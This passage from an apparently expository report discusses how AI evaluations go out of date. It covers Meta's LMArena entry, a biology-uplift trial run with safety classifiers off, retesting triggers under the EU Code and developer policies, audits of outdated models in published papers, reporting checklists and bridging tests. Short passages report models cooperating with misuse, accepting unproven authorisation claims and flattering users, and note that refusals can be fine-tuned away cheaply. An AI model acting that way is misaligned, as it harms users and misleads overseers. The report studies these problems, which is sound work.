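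Meta's LMArena score came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta noted in its announcement, not from the model that people could download. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The site then changed its rules and added the released model, which entered in 32nd place.

The votes were genuine and showed that Meta could make a version of Maverick that people liked, but they gave little information about the released model. The difference between the two versions favoured Meta, and the small print disclosing it was easy to miss. A helpful-only test carries less risk of misleading in the developer's favour because removing refusals normally makes a model look more dangerous, so a developer that relies on the result will tend to be too cautious.

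### A biosecurity trial with a date in its title

Some safety tests combine an unusual AI configuration with ordinary users. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. They attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, working without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

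The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August, for the last 12 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, and the difference wasn't significant. With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

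The study ran with the classifiers off, so it didn't test the products that the public used in 2025. It didn't test the upper bound either, because the participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI and no specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial's title includes "Mid-2025", which makes the treatment's date hard to omit when citing the paper. The date matters because Anthropic judged in September 2026, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That judgement drew on expert ratings and automated tests of a much newer model, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

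### Rules for testing a changed model again

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the EU market, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. It must update that report if it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks, such as further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a serious incident. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must update the report before customers get the new version.

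The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by training compute or elapsed time.

A medical device manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

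Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras if the software still detects at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set. A version that detected 87% would fail. A major strength of this approach is that the standard is set in advance, so the company can't lower it after seeing the result. The approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has no single intended use, or to a medical product built on an alias, whose manufacturer can't describe changes that another company will make.

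AI developers' own rules have used several kinds of trigger for safety assessments. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more processing, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic now publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to existing models if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys them, for example by releasing the weights, or if an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

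| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fourfold increase in effective compute | New tools, prompts or safeguards; cheap fine-tuning |
| Elapsed time | EU update every six months | Anything that happens between two dates |
| Measured capability | Score above a threshold | Changes in behaviour; abilities that the test doesn't cover |
| Declared change | FDA plan; OpenAI's deployment rule | Changes that nobody notices or considers important |

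Compute is easy to measure during training, so a developer can set a compute threshold for safety tests before it knows what the model can do. But removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could make a model much more dangerous with far less compute than that.

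A time-based schedule catches slow changes, such as users becoming more skilled, that the other triggers in the table would miss. But a report produced on such a schedule can be out of date almost immediately. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers its models as of 15 July, and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. To address this, Anthropic described in the Mythos 5.1 system card how the new model changed the report's analysis.

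Measured capability is closest to what matters for misuse, but using it to decide whether a model needs safety testing requires testing the model first. Cheap automated tests can provide this first measurement if they stay informative. Anthropic no longer runs some of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have passed the best human scores. Developers can also change thresholds or leave them vague. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the weapons threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would.

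A capability trigger can also miss a change in behaviour. On Anthropic's combined index of capability, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Opus 5 scored 160.7, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Yet Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users' unproven claims of authorisation.

If the developer announces every change, a declared-change rule can cover prompts and safeguards as well as weights. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch to reduce false alarms, so earlier misuse results may no longer hold. The rule's weakness is that the developer decides which changes count. For example, OpenAI didn't announce the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

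Sometimes a risk assessment needs revising even though the model hasn't changed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against human intentions). In August, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". The EU Code provides for such revisions. It lists serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model, among the reasons to update a report.

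## Reporting the treatment and reading published studies

A reader can judge a study a year later only if the paper states which AI the researchers tested, how they set it up and when they ran the tests. Four audits from 2026 looked at how often papers report these details and how old the tested models were when the papers came out.

### How far the tested models are behind the best ones

The largest audit, by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers 18,574 papers in its September 2026 version. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models in general or by name, and found 112,303 candidates. They then used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to screen titles and abstracts for papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal work. They checked its judgements against a sample they had both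 coded by hand.

The study measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, the study subtracted the score of the highest-rated model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the tests. If a paper's highest-rated model scored 140 when the best available model scored 150, the gap is 10 points.

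The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers had no gap, because they tested the best model available.

The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse stated a test date. For the others, the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the tests took place earlier than assumed, the best model of the time was weaker and the gap was smaller. Assuming 365 days instead of 180 lowers the median to 3.83 points, and assuming testing on the day of publication raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median was 3.52.

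The 3.52 figure is close to the result of assuming a full year's delay. Perhaps many teams tested fairly good models and then took about a year to publish. But papers that state a date may differ from the rest. In medicine 28% of papers gave a date, against 5% in coding, and researchers who record dates may be more careful to choose a recent model. The audit is good evidence that the typical paper tested a model worse than the best one available, but much weaker evidence that the difference was as large as 10 points.

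The gap grew by about 4 points per year of publication. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast.

Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions. They found no significant difference (−0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). A reader who dismisses papers reporting that AI failed at a task because they tested old models should therefore be about as suspicious of papers that report success.

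### What papers leave out

Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off, compared with 21.2% of full texts. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated in the full text whether the model had access to any. More papers (71.9%) described their prompting. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every configuration detail in the audit that applied to their model, and none of the 705 education papers did. The share of papers with complete reporting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

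These figures come from the quarter of papers whose full text was available in machine-readable form, so they may not describe the rest. They also measure only whether a paper mentioned a setting, so a paper that described a poor prompt in one vague sentence would count as reporting it.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a category rather than about the models tested. The share depends on judgement, and the estimate would be 50.2% or 58.6% if it relied on only one or the other of their two human coders. The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication.

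Some of these broad conclusions may be reasonable. The audit treats a study of six developers' leading models the same as a study of one small model, although the first provides much better grounds for writing about language models in general.

News reports can broaden a claim further. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* summarises the Oxford trial of medical advice described earlier as finding that AI often gave wrong health advice. It then notes, crediting the journalist Kevin Roose, that participants used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and that ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. This change is a good reason to name the models tested, but it doesn't show that newer ones would have solved the problem, which Axios attributes mostly to how people asked their questions.

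### Old models in medical trials

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records. It defines a paper's lag as the time from the release of the newest model the paper names to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

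Part of that rise is automatic, because once a developer stops releasing new versions of a model family, the lag in papers about that family grows by one quarter every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of families as in 2023, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Comparing this trend with the actual one, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that the move to newer models offset 56% of the ageing.

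Randomised trials did especially badly. Of the 84 in the records, 58 named a model family in the title or abstract. The median lag for these trials was seven quarters, compared with one quarter for preprints. Of those 58, only half specified a determinate version, and 36 (62%) tested a family that Bin Tareaf and colleagues classify as discontinued, meaning its last release came before 2024.

Trials may report the model version more often than Bin Tareaf and colleagues found. They conclude that nobody can attribute half of the randomised evidence to a particular version, but they searched only titles and abstracts, and some of those trials probably name the version in the methods section. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025), in which 96.9% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the model version. Only 50.9% gave the date of the queries, 49.1% gave the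 exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

#### Model choice or slow research

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials test old models mainly because researchers choose discontinued ones, which they could stop doing, and not because trials take a long time. The age difference disappears among studies of model families that developers were still updating, where randomised trials tested models only 0.02 quarters older than other kinds of empirical study did. If slow research were the cause, they argue, these trials should have been behind as well.

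This argument rests on 22 trials, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge is a small number. A more serious problem is how they measure lag. When a paper names a model family, they use the date of the family's latest release before publication, even if the trial tested a much earlier version. Suppose a trial published in March 2025 tested a model from March 2023, and the family's latest release before publication was in December 2024. The tested model was eight quarters old at publication, but the recorded lag is one quarter. A slow trial can therefore look up to date as long as the developer keeps updating the family, and trials are the group in which Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked for signs of slowness.

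A trial can also end up in the discontinued group because the research was slow. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was using a recent model, but if its trial came out in 2025, the trial counts as a study of a discontinued family, partly because it took two years. Leaving out discontinued families removes many of these slow trials from the comparison.

Researchers' choices probably explain some of the lag, since a team that started a trial in 2025 could have avoided GPT-3.5. But without the date on which each team chose its model, the analysis can't show how much of the lag is due to choice and how much to time.

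Gabashvili used the dates on which journals received manuscripts to measure how old the tested models were at submission. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest tested model was a median of 299 days old when the manuscript arrived, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Most of the ageing therefore happened before peer review. But the 299 days include any delay in adopting the model, as well as the research, the writing and any earlier submissions to other journals.

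Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend that trial teams specify the newest available model when they register the protocol, or design the trial so that they can replace the model. Specifying the newest model is sensible whatever caused the lag. Replacing the model keeps the trial current, but the trial then estimates the effect of a changing service.

### Why the audits disagree about the trend

Gabashvili's November 2026 study covers 1,845 publications that compared language models with each other or with a standard. The table shows the age of the newest model in each, counted from the model's release to the paper's online publication.

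| Year of publication | Median age (days) | 90th percentile (days) | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

The median has been roughly flat since 2025, while Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe a lag that keeps widening. The two studies report similar current levels, since 6.08 quarters is about 555 days. They differ mainly in the recent trend, for several possible reasons.

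One is that Bin Tareaf and colleagues report an average and Gabashvili a median. Suppose five papers in one year tested models aged 200, 400, 530, 800 and 1,000 days, and five papers the next year tested models aged 200, 400, 530, 1,050 and 1,300 days. The median is 530 in both years, but the average rises from 586 to 696. Gabashvili's figures have the same pattern, with a stable middle and an upper tail that keeps growing. A few teams publishing on very old models could therefore raise the average lag even if the typical team isn't falling further behind.

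The time periods matter too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues fit one straight line to the period from 2023 to mid-2026. Most of the increase in Gabashvili's median came before 2025, and a straight line could easily hide a slowdown after that.

The samples also differ. Bin Tareaf and colleagues included reviews and commentaries, which name considerably older models than most studies do, while Gabashvili included only evaluations. Comparisons between early and late years in Gabashvili's sample are unreliable because nearly all the 2024 papers came from existing systematic reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers came from new database searches. This change in sources probably doesn't explain the flat median since 2025, because the median among papers found by searching was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

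Papers can fall further behind even when the age of the models they test is stable. If developers release models more often, a paper on a 530-day-old model is more releases behind than it used to be. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap in capability instead of days and found that it was widening, although the papers they studied run only to April 2026.

The smallest audit, by Iacono, covers 40 publications from July 2025 to July 2026. Iacono chose them for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common any practice is, but readers can check how Iacono coded each one. The newest model each publication tested had a median age of 281 days at publication, with 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Even a recent preprint may have tested only old models. In three posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest model was between 455 and 722 days old. Only seven of the 40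 publications identified a precise build, and three clearly reran some of their tests on a newer model.

### What reporting standards ask for

Several checklists already cover what researchers should report about an AI system. CONSORT-AI (2020) is for clinical trials of AI and extends CONSORT, a widely used standard for reporting randomised trials. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, it adds 14 items, which cover the version of the algorithm, the policy on updates and how people interact with the AI. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is for medical studies of language models and has 19 main items. CHART (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice.

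Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that these standards already require authors to identify the model, so journals only need to enforce them. Gringras and Salahshoor disagree, arguing that neither CONSORT-AI nor TRIPOD-LLM covers all the choices that determine how a language model behaves, such as its reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. They also point out that none of the medical standards is meant for the most common kind of study, in which a team runs an existing model on a set of questions. Both arguments can be right, because better enforcement would lead more papers to report the model version, but not to report details that the standards don't require.

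Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model identifier, the access route, the test dates, the reason for choosing that tier of model, the comparison, reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffold, prompting, sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the model identifier, whether reasoning was on, or the kind of capability it claims to measure (for example, that of the best models or of cheap ones). They estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences.

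The full VERSIO-AI specification has a different rule for rejection, based on the identifier and the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The date belongs in any minimum set because a reader who knows the model and the date can often look up the provider's default settings, its later changes and the alternatives that were available.

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover the human side of a trial much better than the model side. They recommend naming the AI tool and the comparison in the title, tracking how much participants actually used the AI, giving both groups equivalent interfaces, sharing the prompts, and checking whether the results are sensitive to changes in the AI during the study. But none of the 33 specifically covers recording the model version. The accompanying text recommends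 fixing the version, and a table of sample wording includes an instruction to report the model, version, parameters and prompts. A team that used only the list of guidelines as its checklist could easily miss this advice about versions.

| Standard | Written for | What it asks about the AI | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials | Algorithm version, update policy, human interaction with the AI | Settings particular to language models |
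| TRIPOD-LLM | Medical studies of language models | Identity of the model | Full configuration, according to Gringras and Salahshoor |
| CHART | Studies of health advice from chatbots | Identity of the model | Studies outside health |
| VERSIO-AI | Tests of what a model can do | Identifier, dates, tier and most settings | No separate item for safeguards, users' training or changes during a study |
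| The 33 guidelines | Randomised trials of people using AI | Tool, prompts, actual use, effect of changes during the study | No separate item for the model version or reasoning mode |

A team running a trial could sensibly use the 33 guidelines for the participants and VERSIO-AI for the AI system, and add the safeguards and a log of changes. Nobody has yet shown that either list improves research. VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and the 33 guidelines haven't been piloted. The results from Ko and colleagues suggest that authors readily report easy items such as the version, but that journals would have to require the prompt and the date.

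#### A statement about what has changed since

Iacono proposes that papers also include a short "model-currency statement". It gives the test dates and the exact system tested, limits the results to that system, and classifies the main claim by how long it should remain useful. It also lists important releases or changes since the tests, reports whether the team repeated part of the study on a newer model, and gives a date or event that will prompt the next review.

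For the fictional diagnosis study of Medley 4 Large described earlier, the statement might read:

> We ran all tests between 5 and 9 October 2026 on medley-4-large-2026-09-14, through the provider's API, with the settings listed in the appendix. The results apply to that configuration in that week, and we make no claim about later models. The provider has since released Medley 4.5 Large, which may be more accurate, but we have not tested it. We will review this statement when the provider retires the September build.

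The best time to write the part about later releases is when the journal accepts the paper, because a statement written at submission could be several months out of date by publication. Authors can do this even if they have no money for further tests.

Iacono also completed a statement for the audit itself, which relied heavily on ChatGPT to find papers, check dates and draft text. In it, Iacono admits not recording the exact build, the default settings or the session times. Readers still can't reconstruct what ChatGPT did, but they know which information is missing.

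### Rewriting "AI fails at diagnosis"

The hypothetical clinical team at the start tested GPT-4o mini and concluded that language models fail at diagnosis. Suppose the team used 200 written cases, the model got 104 of them right, and 20 hospital doctors who read the same cases averaged 71%. The abstract could have reported this instead:

> In March 2026, we tested GPT-4o mini (July 2024 snapshot) through OpenAI's API, without worked examples, tools or web search. It gave the correct diagnosis in 52% of 200 written cases (95% interval 45% to 59%). Twenty hospital doctors who read the same cases averaged 71%. We did not test larger models or models that reason before answering.

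The past tense and the date make this a report of what happened, so it will still be true when better models come out. Iacono calls this "dated grammar". The configuration identifies which AI the result is about. The comparison with doctors replaces the word "fails", which is unclear on its own because 52% would be poor beside these doctors' average but excellent if they had averaged 30%. The phrase "written cases" keeps readers from assuming that the model examined patients.

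Journalists will probably shorten a paragraph like that, so researchers could offer their own short version, such as "An older, low-cost AI model without web search missed about half of diagnoses". It's only a little longer than "AI fails at diagnosis" and much harder to misread.

A trial needs a slightly different sentence because its result is about people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template with spaces for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its uncertainty, the comparison, the period and the limits of the claim. A completed version might be: "Among 120 junior doctors, access to Medley 4 Large from January to March 2027 raised the share of correct diagnoses by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 11), compared with internet search alone. Whether this holds for senior doctors or other models requires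 further evidence." If a claim doesn't fit the template, it probably goes beyond what the trial supports.

Authors can still make broad claims if they have broad evidence. For example, they could write, "None of the 12 models we tested in March 2026, including the best available from each of five developers, matched the doctors." This claim is much broader than one about a single model, but it still gives the date and the comparison.

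### Questions to ask when a paper leaves details out

Readers can often recover some of the missing information. It makes sense to identify the model and the date first, because many later answers depend on them.

1. Which model did the team test? The appendix, the shared code or the trial's registration may contain an identifier that the main text lacks. If the paper says only "ChatGPT", the reader should list the models that the name could have meant at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor also offer a free online tool, FRONTIERLAG, that returns their audit's results for a paper from its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles).

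2. When did the tests take place? They can't have started before the release of the tested model, and they usually ended before the journal received the manuscript. There are exceptions, since 11 of the 556 articles with a known submission date in Gabashvili's study included a model released after that date, possibly because the team added it during revision.

3. Did the team use an app or an API? If it used an app, the provider's changelog may list changes that fall between the dates of the tests.

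4. Could the model reason, search the web or use other tools? The provider's documentation from that period may give the default settings. The team may have changed them without reporting it, so a default is only a reasonable guess.

5. What did the researchers compare the AI with? If the comparison was with people who had no AI, could they search the internet?

6. If people used the AI, who were they, what help did they get and how much did they use it? These details matter most when a paper reports only that participants "had access".

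7. Could the missing detail change the answer to the reader's own question? If the team averaged 20 runs per question, a missing temperature setting may matter little. If the test cases were available online, whether the model could search the web may matter more than anything else in the paper.

8. What does the claim look like as a dated sentence, with "unknown" in place of each missing detail? "In 2025, an unknown version of ChatGPT, possibly with web search, diagnosed 52% of 200 cases correctly" is still evidence that one version of the product performed at that level on those cases. It isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should use the current version. If the decision depends on one of the unknowns, the reader should ask the authors before relying on the study.

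## Applying an old result to a new version

A hospital that reads a sound trial of a retired model doesn't have to choose between ignoring the trial and repeating it. It can work through these steps, which start with the cheapest:

1. Decide what kind of claim the trial supports, since some kinds go out of date faster than others.
2. Work out why the result came out as it did, and ask whether the new release changes that.
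3. If it might, run a small test of the part most likely to have changed.
4. Repeat the trial with people only if the answer could change a decision and is worth the cost.

### Four types of claim

Iacono sorts claims into four types by how sensitive they are to new releases and other changes. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Type of claim | Example | How quickly it goes out of date | What to do |
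|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | "Model A diagnoses 52% of cases correctly" | Quickly, after a major release or a change of scaffold | Re-test if the conclusion could change |
| Deployed behaviour | "The app refuses 10% of medical questions" | Quickly, after a change to the product, access route or policy | Record the full configuration and check again after such a change |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | "Rewording a question often changes the answer" | Varies, since the pattern can outlast the score | Re-test typical failures |
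| Human and institutional effects | "Pupils who copy answers learn less" | Often slowly | Check whether the effect depends on the model's ability or the product's design |

Nobody has tested this scheme. Iacono offers it as a reporting aid and leaves open whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same row. The last row needs particular care because METR's estimates of how AI affects programmers' speed are about people, yet they may have changed sign within a year.

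One study can support several types of claim, as Reiter's blog post *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* shows with the Oxford trial of medical advice. People using GPT-4o identified a relevant condition in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 34% to 40% for people using Command R+. Reiter considers that ranking uninteresting because it doesn't show how the two models' successors compare. It is more useful to know that people without a language model did better than either group, at 55% to 67%. Reiter finds it very interesting that all three models shared the weakness described earlier, doing much better alone than when members of the public used them. The lesson Reiter finds most interesting is that researchers need good experiments with people to understand how effective a model is.

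A failure that several models share is less likely to be a quirk of one developer's training. But the three models came from the same period, so the failure could still be typical of that generation.

### Finding the mechanism

In the Turkish maths trial, students with GPT Base probably did worse in the exam because they had copied answers during practice. Students can still copy from a newer model that gets more answers right, so a school should expect some harm to persist. A new version that gives hints before answers by default might prevent the copying.

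For AI that gives advice, a simple formula helps to separate the possible causes. Suppose people answer correctly with probability h on their own, and the AI is right with probability p. They follow the AI in a share a of cases, regardless of the quality of its advice, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. With the AI, they are right with probability ap + (1 − a)h. Subtracting h gives the effect of the AI:

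ap + (1 − a)h − h = a(p − h).

Suppose people follow the AI's advice on half of the questions (a = 0.5), the AI is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), and people working alone are right 60% of the time (h = 0.6). The AI then raises the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points. A new release with p = 0.9 would raise it by 15 points if people followed its advice as often. But if a falls to 0.2, perhaps because the new model's explanations are poor or people have read about its mistakes, the gain is only 6 points. A test of the model alone would measure the rise in accuracy from 70% to 90%, but not the drop in how often people follow its advice, which is why they barely benefit from the improvement.

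The formula assumes that people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose they follow the old model 60% of the time when it is right but only about 27% of the time when it is wrong. They still follow it half the time overall, but the effect rises from 5 points to 12. Suppose also that a new model is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are so plausible that people follow its advice half the time, whether it is good or bad. The effect is then 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 10 points, so the new model helps people less than the old one even though it is more accurate.

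### Carrying a result from one setting to another

In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim developed a general theory of this kind of reasoning. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new setting using only the original experiment and ordinary observations of the new setting. They complain that researchers readily list threats to generalisation but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it.

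In the simplest case, only the mix of people differs. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) gives the example of AI that helps programmers find defects in code review. Inexperienced programmers are easier to recruit and, in the example, benefit more, so a trial will overstate the benefit to a company with experienced staff. Suppose AI helps a junior programmer find 4 more defects and a senior one find 1 more. The average gain in a trial with 80% juniors will be 3.4 defects. A company with 30% juniors can reweight the two results and expect a gain of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.9.

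When the model changes, researchers can sometimes reweight by something that happens between the treatment and the outcome. In the advice example, that is whether the AI was right. With a = 0.5 and h = 0.6, people in the old trial answered correctly in 80% of the cases where the AI was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. If the new model is right 90% of the time, the expected share of correct answers is

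0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%,

which is 15 points above the 60% that people manage alone.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Here, the reweighting is valid if the new release changes only how often the advice is right. If it also changes how people respond to the advice, the 80% and 30% no longer apply. With a = 0.2, they would be 68% and 48%. Reweighting the old trial can't detect this change, so somebody has to observe people using the new model.

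The calculation can also go wrong if the old model was right mainly on easy cases, because the 80% then partly reflects how easy those cases were. The new model's extra correct answers will probably be on harder cases. Reweighting easy and hard cases separately would reduce this error.

### Bridging tests

A bridging test is a small, planned re-test on a new release to see whether an earlier conclusion still holds. Iacono recommends one when a claim is important and likely to change. The test should concentrate on cases that could alter the conclusion, such as cases near a decision threshold, difficult items, known types of failure and cases where a mistake would be dangerous. Iacono doesn't suggest a fixed percentage of cases to re-test, because the right number depends on the task and the stakes.

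Testing a new model only on cases that the old model failed can make it look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the old model fails each of 100 cases half the time. A team runs it once, keeps the 50 cases it happened to fail and gives them to the new model, which gets 25 right. The old model would also have got about 25 right on a second attempt. The team should compare fresh runs of both models on the chosen cases. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can use half of the old model's saved runs to choose the cases and the other half for the comparison.

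Difficult cases also can't provide an overall score, so a team that needs one should include a random sample. Suppose a hospital will use a diagnostic model only if its accuracy is above 70%. The fictional Medley 4 Large scored 78%, and its provider has replaced it with Medley 4.5 Large. The hospital collects 100 new cases of the same kind, in case the old ones have leaked into the training data. Before testing the new model, it adopts this rule, so that a disappointing score can't tempt it to move the threshold:

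- If the model gets 79 or more right, the conclusion stands.
- If it gets 61 or fewer right, the hospital withdraws the conclusion.
- For any score in between, the hospital runs a larger test.

The cut-offs are about two standard errors above and below 70. If the new model's true accuracy is 85%, it has about a 96% chance of scoring 79 or more. If its true accuracy is 78%, the same as the old model's score, the chance is a little under half. A small bridging test can therefore confirm a conclusion with a wide margin, but is often inconclusive when the margin is modest.

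The hospital might add 20 cases of heart attack and other emergencies, and investigate if the model misses even one. A perfect score would be weak reassurance, because a model that misses about 14% of such cases still has a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

Iacono advises authors to leave the original analysis unchanged and publish the bridging test as a dated supplement, whatever the result. Readers who still use the old version need the old result, and later readers may want to see how the result changed. Authors can decide in advance what will trigger a bridging test, such as a major release, the retirement of the tested model or a change in its tools. Iacono acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well small bridging tests predict full rerun results.

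A bridging test can also involve people. The hospital could record how often doctors follow the new model's advice, without a control group. With 400 independent decisions, a follow rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the hospital already knows that p = 0.9 and h = 0.6, the effect estimated by the formula a(p − h) has a standard error of 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 points. A randomised trial with 400 decisions in each group would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the formula and the old value of h still hold, so this method suits cases where researchers have already checked the formula in a full trial.

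### Testing many models at once

Researchers can also prepare for later releases by including many models in a study, as the persuasion study did with 19. The appropriate analysis depends on whether they care about those particular models or about models in general.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the model as a fixed effect, so it estimates a separate value for each named model. This suits a company choosing between five products. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which examines how well models' abilities carry over from one language to another, treats models and model families as random effects. That is, it treats them as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much that population varies. Researchers need this estimate to predict the result for a model they haven't tested.

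Suppose the true effects of different AI tutors have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a trial measures each tutor's effect with a standard error of 2 points. A team that has tested one tutor uses its result to predict the effect of a new one. The prediction can be wrong because the new tutor is unusual, because the tested tutor was unusual, or because of chance in the trial. The typical error is

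√(6² + 6² + 2²) = 8.7 points.

If the team has tested nine tutors and uses their average, the error due to the tested tutors shrinks, but the new one may be just as unusual as before:

√(6² + (6² + 2²)/9) = 6.4 points.

Testing more tutors can't bring the error in predicting a new tutor's effect below 6 points, the spread of effects between tutors. With nine tutors and an average effect of 10 points, a 95% range for the new tutor's effect would run from about −2 to 22 points, even if the team knew the spread exactly.

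Recruiting more people for a trial of one tutor helps much less, because even an infinitely large trial would leave an error of 8.5 points. The team would do better to spread the same participants over nine tutors. If each tutor has its own control group, the standard error per tutor rises from 2 to 6 points, but the error in predicting a new tutor's result falls to √(36 + 72/9), or 6.6 points.

Results from nine models by one developer are less informative about other developers' models. Suppose the total variance is 36, with 20 from differences between families and 16 from differences within them. Results from nine models in one family would predict the result for a new model in that family with an error of about 4.3 points. For a model from another family, the error would be about 7.6 points.

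#### Trends over releases

These calculations treat the new model as a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. That assumption fails if the effect trends across releases. Suppose the effects of nine successive releases are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 points. Their average is 10 and their standard deviation is 5.5, which looks like ordinary variation between models. But if the trend continues, the tenth release will have an effect of 20, twice the average. Including older releases in the average would make it a worse prediction.

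Researchers can fit a line through the results instead, but predictions for the next release depend on the trend continuing. Many of the effects that Queen and Zou retested shrank in newer models, so an average over old models would often have been misleading too.

#### Merali's experiments

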